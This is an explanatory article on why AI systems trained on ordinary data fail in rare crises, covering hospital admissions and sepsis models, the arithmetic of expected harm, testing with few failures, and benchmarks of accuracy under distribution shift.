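# Brittleness of AI systems in rare crises outside their training data

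## Why a crisis is hard for a system trained on ordinary conditions

A brittle AI system tends to work well under familiar conditions but fail, often without warning, under unfamiliar ones. Most AI systems in use learn from past records, the great majority of which describe ordinary days. Hospitals, banks, grid operators and armies keep the same systems running through pandemics, heatwaves, market panics and wars, when a wrong output can do far more harm than usual.

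The strongest version of this worry comes from finance. In *AI and financial stability*, Daníelsson (2025) pointed out that the financial system generates terabytes of data every day but crises come about once in 43 years, so nearly all the data describe typical outcomes. (If crises struck at random at that rate, a bank's records from 20 years would have about a five-in-eight chance of containing none.) Each crisis also differs in detail from the last, and nobody can observe how banks and authorities react to severe stress until it happens. Daníelsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, concluded that "AI knowledge is negatively correlated with the importance of decisions". He calls this wrong-way risk, a finance term for an exposure that grows as the other party becomes less able to pay.

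Trust in AI makes this problem worse. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Union's financial-risk watchdog, describes AI as "history-constrained" and warns that superior performance in good times can lead people to rely on it too much. The people who might have caught its errors may then have stopped checking for them by the time a crisis comes.

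### How a model learns, and what its test score promises

In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) built a model to predict, soon after a patient reaches the emergency department, whether that patient will need a hospital bed. They used records of 82,402 visits to Southampton General Hospital in England between April 2019 and April 2020. Each record lists the model's inputs (age, mode of arrival, main complaint, vital signs and past conditions) and the outcome (admitted or discharged).

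Fitting the model means adjusting it until its predictions match the recorded answers as closely as possible. The Southampton team used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small branching rules, each correcting some of the error that the earlier ones left. The procedure keeps any patterns that reduce the total error, even if they are unrelated to why people need hospital beds. In the simplest version, every record counts equally. If one visit in a thousand took place during an emergency, a model that got all of those visits wrong would lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, so fitting would do little to correct those errors.

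The team fitted the model to 40,309 visits and tested it on 37,367 later ones from before the pandemic. It scored 0.856, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen discharged one. Because this score is an average over the test records, it is a reliable guide only for new patients who come from the same mix and whom staff treat in the same way. The score fell to 0.826 on 4,726 visits from the first weeks of the pandemic.

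A model's *training distribution* is the range and frequency of conditions in the data it learned from. *Distribution shift* is any difference between those conditions and the conditions in which the model is used. It can build up without a crisis. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, fitted an admissions model to visits from 2016 and 2017 at a hospital in Perth, Australia, and ran it on visits from 2018 to 2023. They also fitted a second model to distinguish the old visits from the new. It scored 0.701, where guessing would score 0.5, so the later patients looked different from the earlier ones.

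A *tail event* is an event so rare that the training data contain few or no examples of it. *Extrapolation* is prediction for inputs or outcomes beyond the range seen in training. Tail events often force a model to extrapolate, but a model can also fail in a crisis when every input is within that range.

### Three ways a crisis does damage

If *x* stands for the inputs and *y* for the correct answer, the training distribution combines *p(x)*, how common each kind of patient is, with *p(y|x)*, how often a patient of that kind needs a bed. In an *input shift* (also called covariate shift or, in the Southampton paper, data drift), *p(x)* changes but *p(y|x)* stays the same. In a *relationship shift*, or concept shift, *p(y|x)* changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. A crisis can cause either shift, and it can also disrupt things that neither term describes.

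The mildest input shift is a change in the proportions of familiar cases. English emergency departments saw 57% fewer visits in April 2020 than a year earlier. At Southampton, walk-in patients with wounds stayed away while older and sicker people kept coming, but the model's training data had included all these kinds of patient. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a statistical correction that weights each old record by *p\*(x)/p₀(x)*, the current frequency of such patients divided by their frequency in training. If elderly ambulance arrivals have become twice as common, each old record of one counts double. The correction fails as *p₀(x)* approaches zero, because a handful of records then carry enormous weights and make the estimate unstable, and it is impossible when the training data contain no such patients.

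Suppose a model that forecasts demand at a hospital's emergency department uses outdoor temperature as an input, and no day in its training data was hotter than 34°C. A decision tree can only split within the range of its training data, so its hottest branch might cover everything above 31°C. It would then treat a record 40°C day like a 32°C day and give no sign that anything was unusual. A model that fits a straight line would extend the line instead, and its forecast might be too high or too low. Neither model has any data on how 40°C affects the department.

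Fever is the standard example of relationship shift. Hospitals use an alerting model from the software company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch the model off in April 2020, because COVID-19 had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis and spurious alerts were accumulating. The admissions model has the same problem. Staff might have sent a 50-year-old with a fever and slightly fast breathing home in 2019, kept the same patient in for observation in April 2020, and sent the patient home again two weeks later, when the wards were full. The inputs are identical each time. More records from 2019 would not help, since they would only reinforce the 2019 answer.

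It is difficult to tell the two shifts apart while they are happening. Duckworth and colleagues could not say which one caused the drop at Southampton. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients setting off Epic's sepsis alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. A broken relationship could explain the rise, but the hospitals had also cancelled planned surgery, which left them with sicker patients. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The distinction matters because reweighting old records can repair a modest input shift, whereas a relationship shift calls for new records, which are scarce in the first weeks of a crisis. As Amodei and colleagues stress, it is impossible to tell from inputs alone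 whether the old relationship still holds, so a repair that assumes it does can fail without anyone noticing.

In the third kind of damage, the computers a model runs on fail, though the model is intact. On 19 July 2022, when London reached 40°C, the heat brought down both data centres at Guy's and St Thomas', a large hospital trust in the city. The centres ran the trust's 371 older IT systems, and each was meant to back up the other. According to the trust's own review, Guy's and St Thomas' (2023), most clinical systems failed, staff switched to paper, and near-complete recovery took several weeks, partly because few people understood the old systems in detail. An admissions model running on those computers would have produced no output, regardless of its test score.

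Partial failure can be worse, because the model keeps running. When the date of a patient's last admission was blank, the Perth team set the time since last admission to three years. This is sensible on a normal day, when a blank usually means that the patient has not been in recently. Time since last admission was also the model's most useful input, and a recent stay pushed the prediction towards admission. If the link to the records failed while the triage desk kept working, the model would treat every patient as last admitted three years ago, and its forecast of beds needed would probably fall while the hospital was in trouble. Driverless cars similarly depend on working traffic lights and remote human helpers, as a blackout in San Francisco showed in December 2025.

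### The worry in AI safety, and why it concerns accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists distributional shift as one of five research problems for the field. Its authors, most of them then at Google Brain and OpenAI, had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones while reporting high confidence. The paper says that a model under new conditions should often still perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. It also notes that there may not be time to ask when a decision is urgent.

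In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) emphasized "black swans", rare and extreme events outside past experience. They cited the 2010 Flash Crash, which automated trading systems helped cause and then could not handle. The systems overreacted to odd market movements and to one another, wiping out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. The researchers also doubted that bigger datasets would be enough, since petabytes of driving data had not, by 2021, made self-driving cars reliable around stop signs printed on shirts or held upside down by a traffic officer.

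More recently, *Position* (2025), which urges AI safety researchers to plan for such shocks, restated the point as a theorem. It considers an agent whose internal model of the world treats certain rare, very bad states as impossible. In any environment rich enough to contain such states, there is a gap between how well the agent's plan should work according to that model and how well it actually works, and further training on familiar data does not close it. The result depends on the agent treating those states as impossible, and a hospital could not use it to calculate the gap for its own AI system.

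These failures can happen without anyone intending harm. Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where designers had a certain task in mind, but the system they deployed produced harmful and unexpected results. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) contrast accidents with misuse, in which a person uses AI unethically, but they add that incentives often contribute to accidents. For example, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, it had detected her in time to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared it would make the car look jumpy compared with its rivals.

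A system can also fail in a crisis without having misaligned goals. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use "misalignment" for harm that a system causes knowingly, against its developer's intent, and "mistakes" for harm it causes without realising. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.

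The same Google DeepMind researchers argue that standard safety engineering, such as testing, has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well on AI. But they count harm as severe only if it is significant to humanity as a whole, which would exclude a bad month in a city's hospitals. Testing also covers only the conditions that someone thought to test. And one of their remedies, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, is hard to apply to a system that was already in routine use when the stakes rose.

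### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that AI fails in crises may mean any of three things.

One claim is that a system makes more errors, or worse ones, in a crisis than in normal times. The Southampton scores support this, though they dropped only slightly.

Another claim is that the system does worse in a crisis than its *fallback* would. The fallback is whatever takes over when the system stops, such as a person, a simpler rule or a safe halt. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 as events that large groups of humans handled poorly, and conclude that AI will need to be more robust than people are. A model whose error rate doubles may still make fewer mistakes than an exhausted triage team whose error rate has tripled. Fallbacks can also hold up better than expected. During the weeks it worked on paper, Guy's and St Thomas' carried out only about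 two-thirds of its usual diagnostic tests, yet by January 2023 its review had found one case of moderate harm to a patient and none of serious harm.

The last claim is that most of the harm from AI errors falls in crises. It depends on frequency and cost as well as on error rates. If a fraction *f* of a system's decisions fall in crises, the claim holds when

Rare crises can account for more of a system's expected harm than ordinary conditions do. If *f* is the fraction of decisions made in a crisis, this happens when *f* × (crisis error rate) × (average harm from a crisis error) > (1 − *f*) × (normal error rate) × (average harm from a normal error).

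A system can perform much worse in a crisis and still do most of its damage on ordinary days, because there are so many of them. It can also perform as well as usual in a crisis and do most of its damage there, if each error does enough harm. Daníelsson's wrong-way risk combines the first claim with a point about stakes but does not settle the other two. Gita Gopinath went further in the IMF's *Crisis Amplifier?* (2024), a speech on how AI could deepen a recession. She described, as a risk rather than a prediction, AI models all moving quickly into safe assets at once and driving prices down.

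Someone judging a particular system, such as an admissions model a hospital is considering buying, can start with the third claim and estimate roughly how many decisions the model would influence in a bad month and how much harm a wrong one would do. If the answer is very little, the remaining checks can be brief. The buyer can next look at how much accuracy the model loses on data from other years and places, and then at how similar systems performed in real crises, for which COVID-19 provides many examples. The buyer should then ask what else would fail at the same moment, such as the second data centre or the same vendor's model at the hospital across town. The answers bear on whether to choose a *narrow predictive model* like this one, which predicts one quantity from one kind of data, or a *general reasoning model*, a large language model that can reason in text about situations nobody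 specifically trained it for. The hospital should then test its choice against emergencies that have not happened yet, decide how staff will notice that the model is out of its range and who will take over when it is, and practise that handover with the screens off.

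## How much of the expected harm falls in crises

Multiplying a model's average error rate by the average harm an error would cause underestimates expected harm whenever errors are more frequent in the cases where they would do the most harm. A hospital considering an admissions model could easily make this mistake, because it will usually see a single accuracy figure, averaged over a test set.

### Average error and average stakes

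For each decision, let *e* be the chance that the system gets it wrong under the conditions of the moment, and let *s*, the stakes, be the average harm a wrong answer would do under those conditions. The expected harm of that decision is *e* × *s*, and the average over all decisions is E[*es*]. The covariance of *e* and *s* measures how far they rise and fall together:

Cov(*e*, *s*) = E[(*e* − E[*e*])(*s* − E[*s*])] = E[*es*] − E[*e*]E[*s*]

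Rearranging gives:

expected harm = mean error × mean stakes + covariance of error and stakes

If a system errs more when the stakes are high, the covariance between errors and stakes is positive, and multiplying their averages underestimates the expected harm. This is a mathematical statement of Daníelsson's wrong-way risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 100,000 decisions, 0.5% of them in crises. It is wrong on 1% of ordinary decisions and 20% of crisis decisions. An ordinary error causes 1 unit of harm and a crisis error causes 500. The model then makes 995 ordinary errors, which cause 995 units of harm, and 100 crisis errors, which cause 50,000. Its overall error rate is about 1.1%, barely above the ordinary rate, yet 98% of the harm falls in crises. Averaged over all decisions, the harm an error would cause is about 3.5 units. Multiplying that average by the overall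 error rate and the number of decisions gives a total of about 3,800 units, but the true total is 50,995, about 13 times as much.

The shortcut fails because 3.5 units is the average loss over all decisions, most of which the model got right. The decisions it got wrong led to losses of about 47 units each. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, Srivastava (2026) calculates expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm, times the average severity of that harm. This avoids the mistake because each factor depends on the one before. At a hospital, the middle factor might depend on a senior nurse who rereads the discharge list to catch mistakes before patients leave. A crisis can raise all three factors at once, since the model errs more, the nurse has no time to reread the list, and a patient who comes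 back may find no bed. Srivastava asks for separate evidence on each factor, so a test of the model's accuracy cannot replace a test of the nurse's checks.

### Concentrated harm without brittleness

Now suppose the model is wrong only 1% of the time in crises too. It makes 5 crisis errors, which cause 2,500 of the 3,495 units of total harm. About 72% of the harm still falls in crises, only because the stakes are higher there. The covariance is zero, so the product of the averages is exact. A system can therefore do most of its harm in crises without being brittle. Brittleness accounts for the roughly 15-fold difference between the two totals.

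The result depends heavily on the assumption that a crisis error does 500 times as much harm as an ordinary one, a ratio that a real hospital could only guess. If the ratio were 50, the brittle model would still do 83% of its harm in crises, but the steady model would do only 20%.

The fallback, triage staff working without the model, could cause more or less harm than the brittle model, depending on how often staff make errors in crises. Suppose they would be wrong 3% of the time on ordinary days and 10% of the time in crises. They would cause 27,985 units of harm, a little over half of what the brittle model causes, even though their average error rate is nearly three times as high. If exhaustion pushed their crisis error rate to 30%, they would cause 77,985 units, and the brittle model would be the better choice. The two would cause equal harm if the staff were wrong about 19% of the time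 in crises. A hospital that knows only how its staff perform on ordinary days therefore cannot tell whether they or the model would cause less harm.

It could also use the model on ordinary days and staff in crises. With staff at 10%, the total would fall to 25,995 units, slightly less than with staff throughout. But this small gain could disappear if staff get worse at the task because they no longer do it every day.

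### Why a clean record proves little

The crisis error rate matters most in these calculations and is the hardest number to measure. If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, each with the same failure probability *p*, the 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equals 5%. It is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning that zero observed events do not mean zero risk to a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

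Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 5% for *n* gives the number of trials without a failure needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a failure rate is below *p*. This takes 29 trials for a rate of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Showing that a system fails in fewer than 1% of crises therefore takes about 300 crises. At Daníelsson's rate of one financial crisis every 43 years, collecting them would take almost 13,000 years.

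Three hundred decisions from one heatwave provide less information than 300 independent ones, because a model that errs on a 40°C day may make the same error for every patient. If the errors within a crisis have a correlation of ρ, then *n* decisions carry roughly as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 300 decisions are worth about 10. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, show how much assuming independence can matter, using California's records of self-driving test cars dropping out of autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's rate of these events per mile seemed to fall slightly. Once the researchers allowed for more variation than independent events would produce, they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero.

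The same arithmetic applies to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs from an AI model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that 520 prompts without a harmful answer barely distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because a clean record is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower. Kaur still considers such tests useful, since 299 prompts are enough for harms that occur 1% of the time. Kaur also compares a suspected failure rate with a rate half as high, and finds that a clean record over *n* trials is more informative than a single failure only when the suspected rate is above about 0.69/*n*. For a system that has been through ten crises, that threshold is about 7%, and below it one failure in the ten would be stronger evidence than a clean record.

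A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can require fewer trials. Kaur gives the example of a test that an unsafe model fails nine times in ten and a safe one fails once in ten. A single pass cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. About 4,400 prompts without a failure would cut the odds by the same amount if an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%. But it is hard for a hospital to know which test would separate brittle models from sound ones in an emergency it has never seen.

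Testers can also estimate how likely they are to meet a type of failure they have not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on that probability, which tightens as testing continues. In one simulation, each trial drew 3,000 sessions at random from a pool of 4,961, and the bound applied to that same pool. A bound computed from ordinary days would not apply to a crisis, because the crisis cases come from a different pool.

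### Measures that look past the average

*Worst-group error* is the highest error rate among groups that the tester defines, such as crisis and ordinary decisions. *Conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 1%. In the worked example, the worst 1% of the brittle model's decisions are its 100 crisis errors and 900 of its ordinary errors, and their average cost is 50.9 units.

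| Measure | Brittle model | Steady model | Either model, tested only on ordinary days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Worst-group error | 20% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 1% of decisions | 50.9 units | 3.5 units | 1.0 unit |
| Mean harm per decision | 0.51 units | 0.035 units | 0.01 units |

The two models have nearly the same average error but differ clearly on the other measures. None of these measures helps if the test data contain no crises.

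Worst-group error ignores stakes, so the worst group may be one where errors do little harm, such as patients with sprained ankles. It is also unreliable for small groups. Ten crisis records without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. The tester should define groups by what people knew at the time, because scoring forecasts only on days that turned out extreme can favour a forecaster who always predicts disaster.

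Conditional value at risk takes stakes into account, but it requires someone to put a number on each harm, and a few rare cases can determine the result. When calculated per decision, it gives the same result for 100 errors spread over ten years as for 100 errors in one night, when a hospital has no spare staff to correct them. Adding up losses by week and then averaging the worst weeks would fix that, but it would still not show whether another hospital nearby had failed on the same night.

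### Consistency over repeated tries

General reasoning models can give different answers to the same question, so testing them on a single try may overstate their reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 86% on this stricter measure. The same five solved every family when occasional success was enough.

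If errors occurred at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right for only about 61% of families. The leaders did much better, so their errors must cluster in particular questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. Clustering helps buyers because they can more easily avoid using a model where it is known to be weak than guard against errors that could occur anywhere.

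The exam shows that a high average can coexist with repeated failures on simple tasks. The 86% is not an estimate of reliability in everyday use, let alone in an emergency, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at these questions, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

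Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked for similar gaps in AI agents, which take actions such as changing a booking. They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail. Twelve metrics covered whether agents behaved consistently, withstood disruption, reported lower confidence when they were likely to be wrong and avoided serious harm. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved slightly, much less than accuracy. *Calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen, improved noticeably, but consistency did not.

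Rabanser and colleagues point out that two models with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, which is a reason to measure reliability separately. One objection is that models will become reliable as they improve, and the researchers accept that a model with perfect accuracy would be reliable. The newest models in their study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors. But the best model on the Google exam, GPT-6.2 Astra, still had a gap of 7.6 percentage points between the share of families it could solve and the share it solved every time.

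These metrics can mislead when used to judge how agents would perform in a crisis. The consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that fails an emergency task every time gets the maximum score of 1. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but the team injected those faults at a fixed probability of 20%. In an outage like the one at Guy's and St Thomas', most tools would fail together and stay down for days.

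The researchers left safety out of their overall score because averaging could hide a rare catastrophe. Their safety score multiplies the probability of breaking a rule by the average severity of violations, which correctly accounts for errors being more common where they are more severe. But the most severe violations score only four times as high as the mildest. If crisis errors in the worked example were four times as harmful as ordinary ones, instead of 500 times, crises would account for 29% of the harm instead of 98%.

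### When the average is good enough

For many systems the average error rate is the right number to use. If every error does the same harm, the covariance is zero however much accuracy varies. At 1 unit of harm per error, the brittle model's 100 crisis errors would account for only 9% of its harm. The errors of a model that predicts which patients will miss a routine appointment may be almost equally harmful. Human review can also even out the stakes by stopping the most harmful mistakes, but only while the reviewer has time to review. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent with a 90% success rate whose failures nobody can predict. Such an agent could be worth having when a person checks its work, but not when it works alone.

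The average on ordinary days is also enough to judge a system that never operates in a crisis. Switching the brittle model off before every crisis would cut the harm from its errors to 995 units, though the hospital would still bear any harm its fallback caused. If the hospital switched the model off for only 90% of crisis decisions, the model would still make 10 crisis errors, causing 5,000 units of harm, or 83% of its remaining total. To bring that share below half, the hospital would have to switch it off for more than 98% of crisis decisions, including those in the first hours, before anyone had declared an emergency.

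## Measuring how much accuracy a model loses on new data

The usual way to measure the loss is to hold back all the records from one place, period or source, train the model on the rest, and compare its score on the held-back records with its ordinary test score. A group of five hospitals could train an admissions model on four of them and test it on the fifth, or train it on three years of visits and test it on the fourth. A buyer can ask for this test before a crisis happens.

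The comparison misleads if the new records are harder to predict. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. Densely packed wheat is harder to pick out, so if the North American fields are denser, even a model trained on them would score lower. The paper's remedy is to test two models on the same North American photographs, one trained only on European photographs and the other on a mixture from both continents. The difference between their scores is the loss due to the shift. The fall from 0.856 to 0.826 at Southampton was not measured this way, so part of it may be because patients in the first weeks of the pandemic were harder for any model to predict.

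### The second ImageNet test

A model can lose a tenth of its accuracy on a new test set even when the people who build the set try to copy the old one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set of 10,000 photographs for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare image classifiers. They repeated the original procedure, searching the same photo-sharing site for pictures from a similar period and paying online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

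Chance could explain only about one percentage point of the drop. Years of tuning models to the old test photographs did not seem to explain the rest, because the newest models should then have lost the most accuracy, and they tended to lose slightly less. The team concluded that the new photographs were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the models' accuracy almost exactly matched their original scores.

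The losses also followed a regular pattern across all the models. New accuracy was close to 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points, so a model that scored 80% on the old test would score about 69% on the new one. The ranking of the models barely changed.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used this regularity to separate robustness from accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% on new data and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second loses far more but is still slightly better on the new data. If β(*x*) is the shifted accuracy that standard models with ordinary accuracy *x* usually reach, a model's *effective robustness* is

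ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

On the ImageNet line above, a model with 80% ordinary accuracy and 71% shifted accuracy would have an effective robustness of about 2.4 points. The team tested 204 models in 213 conditions and found that most techniques meant to make models robust gave no effective robustness on unmodified photographs. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes helped a little. A model trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points, and one trained on 300 million of Google's pictures lost 0.23 points.

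Resistance to artificial damage, such as added noise or simulated fog, at best weakly predicted performance on real new photographs. A supplier that shows its model stays accurate on randomly corrupted records has therefore shown little about how it will perform at a new hospital. Effective robustness can also mislead a buyer, because a hospital in a crisis needs accuracy under crisis conditions, whatever the model scored before. Models hardened against tiny malicious changes to an image gained 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames, but hardening lowered one common model design's accuracy on shifted data by an average of 8.5 points.

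### Real applications and the straight line

WILDS extended these tests to ten datasets from practical work. Four of them show the range:

| Task | What is new in the test data | Ordinary score | Score on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding heads of wheat | Countries | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use from satellite images, worst region | Later years | 48.6% | 32.3% |
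| Completing names in computer code | Software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Only the wheat and satellite comparisons hold the test data fixed, so some of the tumour model's loss could come from harder slides. Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed for such shifts. On the tumour slides, all three did worse than ordinary training, though results varied widely between runs. The clear success was in detecting toxic comments, where a method that concentrates on the worst-scoring group raised that group's accuracy from 56% to 70%. That group was a minority, but the training data included it. A hospital with a few hundred records from past heatwaves could try the same method, but a hospital with none would have no records to weight more heavily.

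In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's ordinary accuracy against its shifted accuracy. After they stretched both scales near 0% and 100%, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. On the satellite images, ordinary accuracy accounted for 98% of the variation in shifted accuracy. Models built with old and new methods lay on the same line. Training for longer or on more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not above it, so more records of ordinary days might raise crisis accuracy only as much as they raise overall accuracy.

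The tumour slides were an exception. Models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Two suppliers could therefore truthfully quote the same test score for models that perform very differently once installed.

A simple mathematical model from the same paper helps explain when a line appears. It assumes two classes of cases whose measurements scatter around two centres. The shift pulls the centres closer together by a factor α, spreads the measurements out by a factor γ, and pushes everything in a random direction. If each case has many measurements, the random push has little effect, and shifted accuracy on the stretched scale is about α/γ times ordinary accuracy. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model at 90% falls to about 82%. The result requires the push to be unrelated to what the models learned. If the shift instead reverses a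 shortcut that the models rely on, their accuracies may no longer follow the line.

### What large pretrained models changed

OpenAI trained its CLIP models on a very large collection of captioned images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that these models, without further training on ImageNet, shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted data by up to 75%. This was a much larger improvement than Taori and colleagues had found for any earlier technique.

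CLIP's robustness seems to come from the breadth of its training data rather than from the captions themselves. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared models trained on ImageNet pictures with captions to models trained on the same pictures with category labels. Both kinds fell roughly on the same line, far below OpenAI's models.

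*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than standard models on shifts that don't occur naturally. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that further training on ImageNet also removes part of CLIP's robustness advantage. A hospital that adapts a large general model to its own ordinary records may therefore make the model less robust, so it should test the model again afterwards.

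Pretraining also makes it harder to know which data is new to a model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that standard tests are too easy for large models, possibly because the supposedly unseen kinds of image were in their training data. A test based on a past disaster could likewise be too easy for a large language model if its training data included accounts of that disaster.

### Where the line holds in 2026, and where it breaks

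Tables of patient records are closer to an admissions model's work than photographs are. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models pretrained on large numbers of tables. These models make predictions for a new table after reading example rows. The tests covered loan repayment, voter turnout and lead in children's blood. Scores, on the same scale as Southampton's, fell by between 0.003 and 0.060, with the largest losses when the test children differed from the training children in household poverty. Models that did better on familiar data still tended to do better on new data, so these newer models had no special robustness. The paper inconsistently reports that every model lost accuracy and that some improved slightly. Across 14 other datasets, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) found changes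 in accuracy ranging from catastrophic to benign for two leading models of this type.

In vision, a model's design can still affect its accuracy on new data. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) tested a network built to treat quarter-turn rotations of an image consistently, which suits tissue slides because they have no natural top. The network beat a standard one by 2.25 points on tumour slides from unfamiliar hospitals, and by as much as 8.81 points on one slide. Some of that gain may come from the network being more accurate on all data, which would not count as effective robustness.

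Language models can lose accuracy when only the wording changes. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), rephrasing the sentences in a simple task, identifying who received an object, cut accuracy from 98% to 71%. Adding a distractor to multiple-choice exam questions cut it from 65% to 55%, while lengthening the input in another task lowered it by only one point. Separately, *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found that models' accuracy on logic puzzles generally declined as the puzzles became harder. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger, but the 10-point gap between single tries and consistent success on Google's exam suggests that it is still worth testing models with varied questions.

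The most serious challenge to the straight line between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data is that an average can hide groups of examples where the trend reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They found such groups in widely used tests, and some made up more than half of the shifted data. The examples in each group share recognisable features, so the groups are not random. Because the method deliberately looks for these groups, it shows that they exist but not how often a hospital would meet one. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from the researchers' university department, MIT EECS, reports that chest X-ray models that were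 better at diagnosis overall were worse for patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or disease of the lining around the lungs.

Mislabelled training data can also reverse the line, so that the models that fit the familiar data best do worst on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, proved for a simple classifier that wrong training labels, combined with many irrelevant inputs, can produce large errors on new data. A buyer should therefore compare candidate models on data from the held-back hospital, and within groups of patients, before choosing the one with the best ordinary score.

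### Why a new hospital is not a crisis

Most of these tests involve moderate shifts. Koh and colleagues chose training and test data that resemble each other, because no model could cope with arbitrary changes. For example, tissue slides from a new hospital differ mainly in how the laboratory stained them. A study cited in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) found that the image tests it examined covered only a narrow range of shifts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the straight line appears because popular tests leave out the shifts in which a model's shortcuts become harmful.

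The tests can also exaggerate the loss of accuracy. WILDS includes datasets that showed large losses and leaves out others that did not, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places. Its average loss is therefore not an estimate of how much accuracy a model would lose in a typical change of place or year.

Tests on new data usually leave out the disruptions of an emergency department's worst week, such as staff changing their admission rules or a record system failing. If a model loses a lot of accuracy at a new hospital on an ordinary day, that is a good reason to distrust it in a heatwave, but a small loss is much weaker evidence that it can be trusted.

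### Splitting the loss to choose a repair

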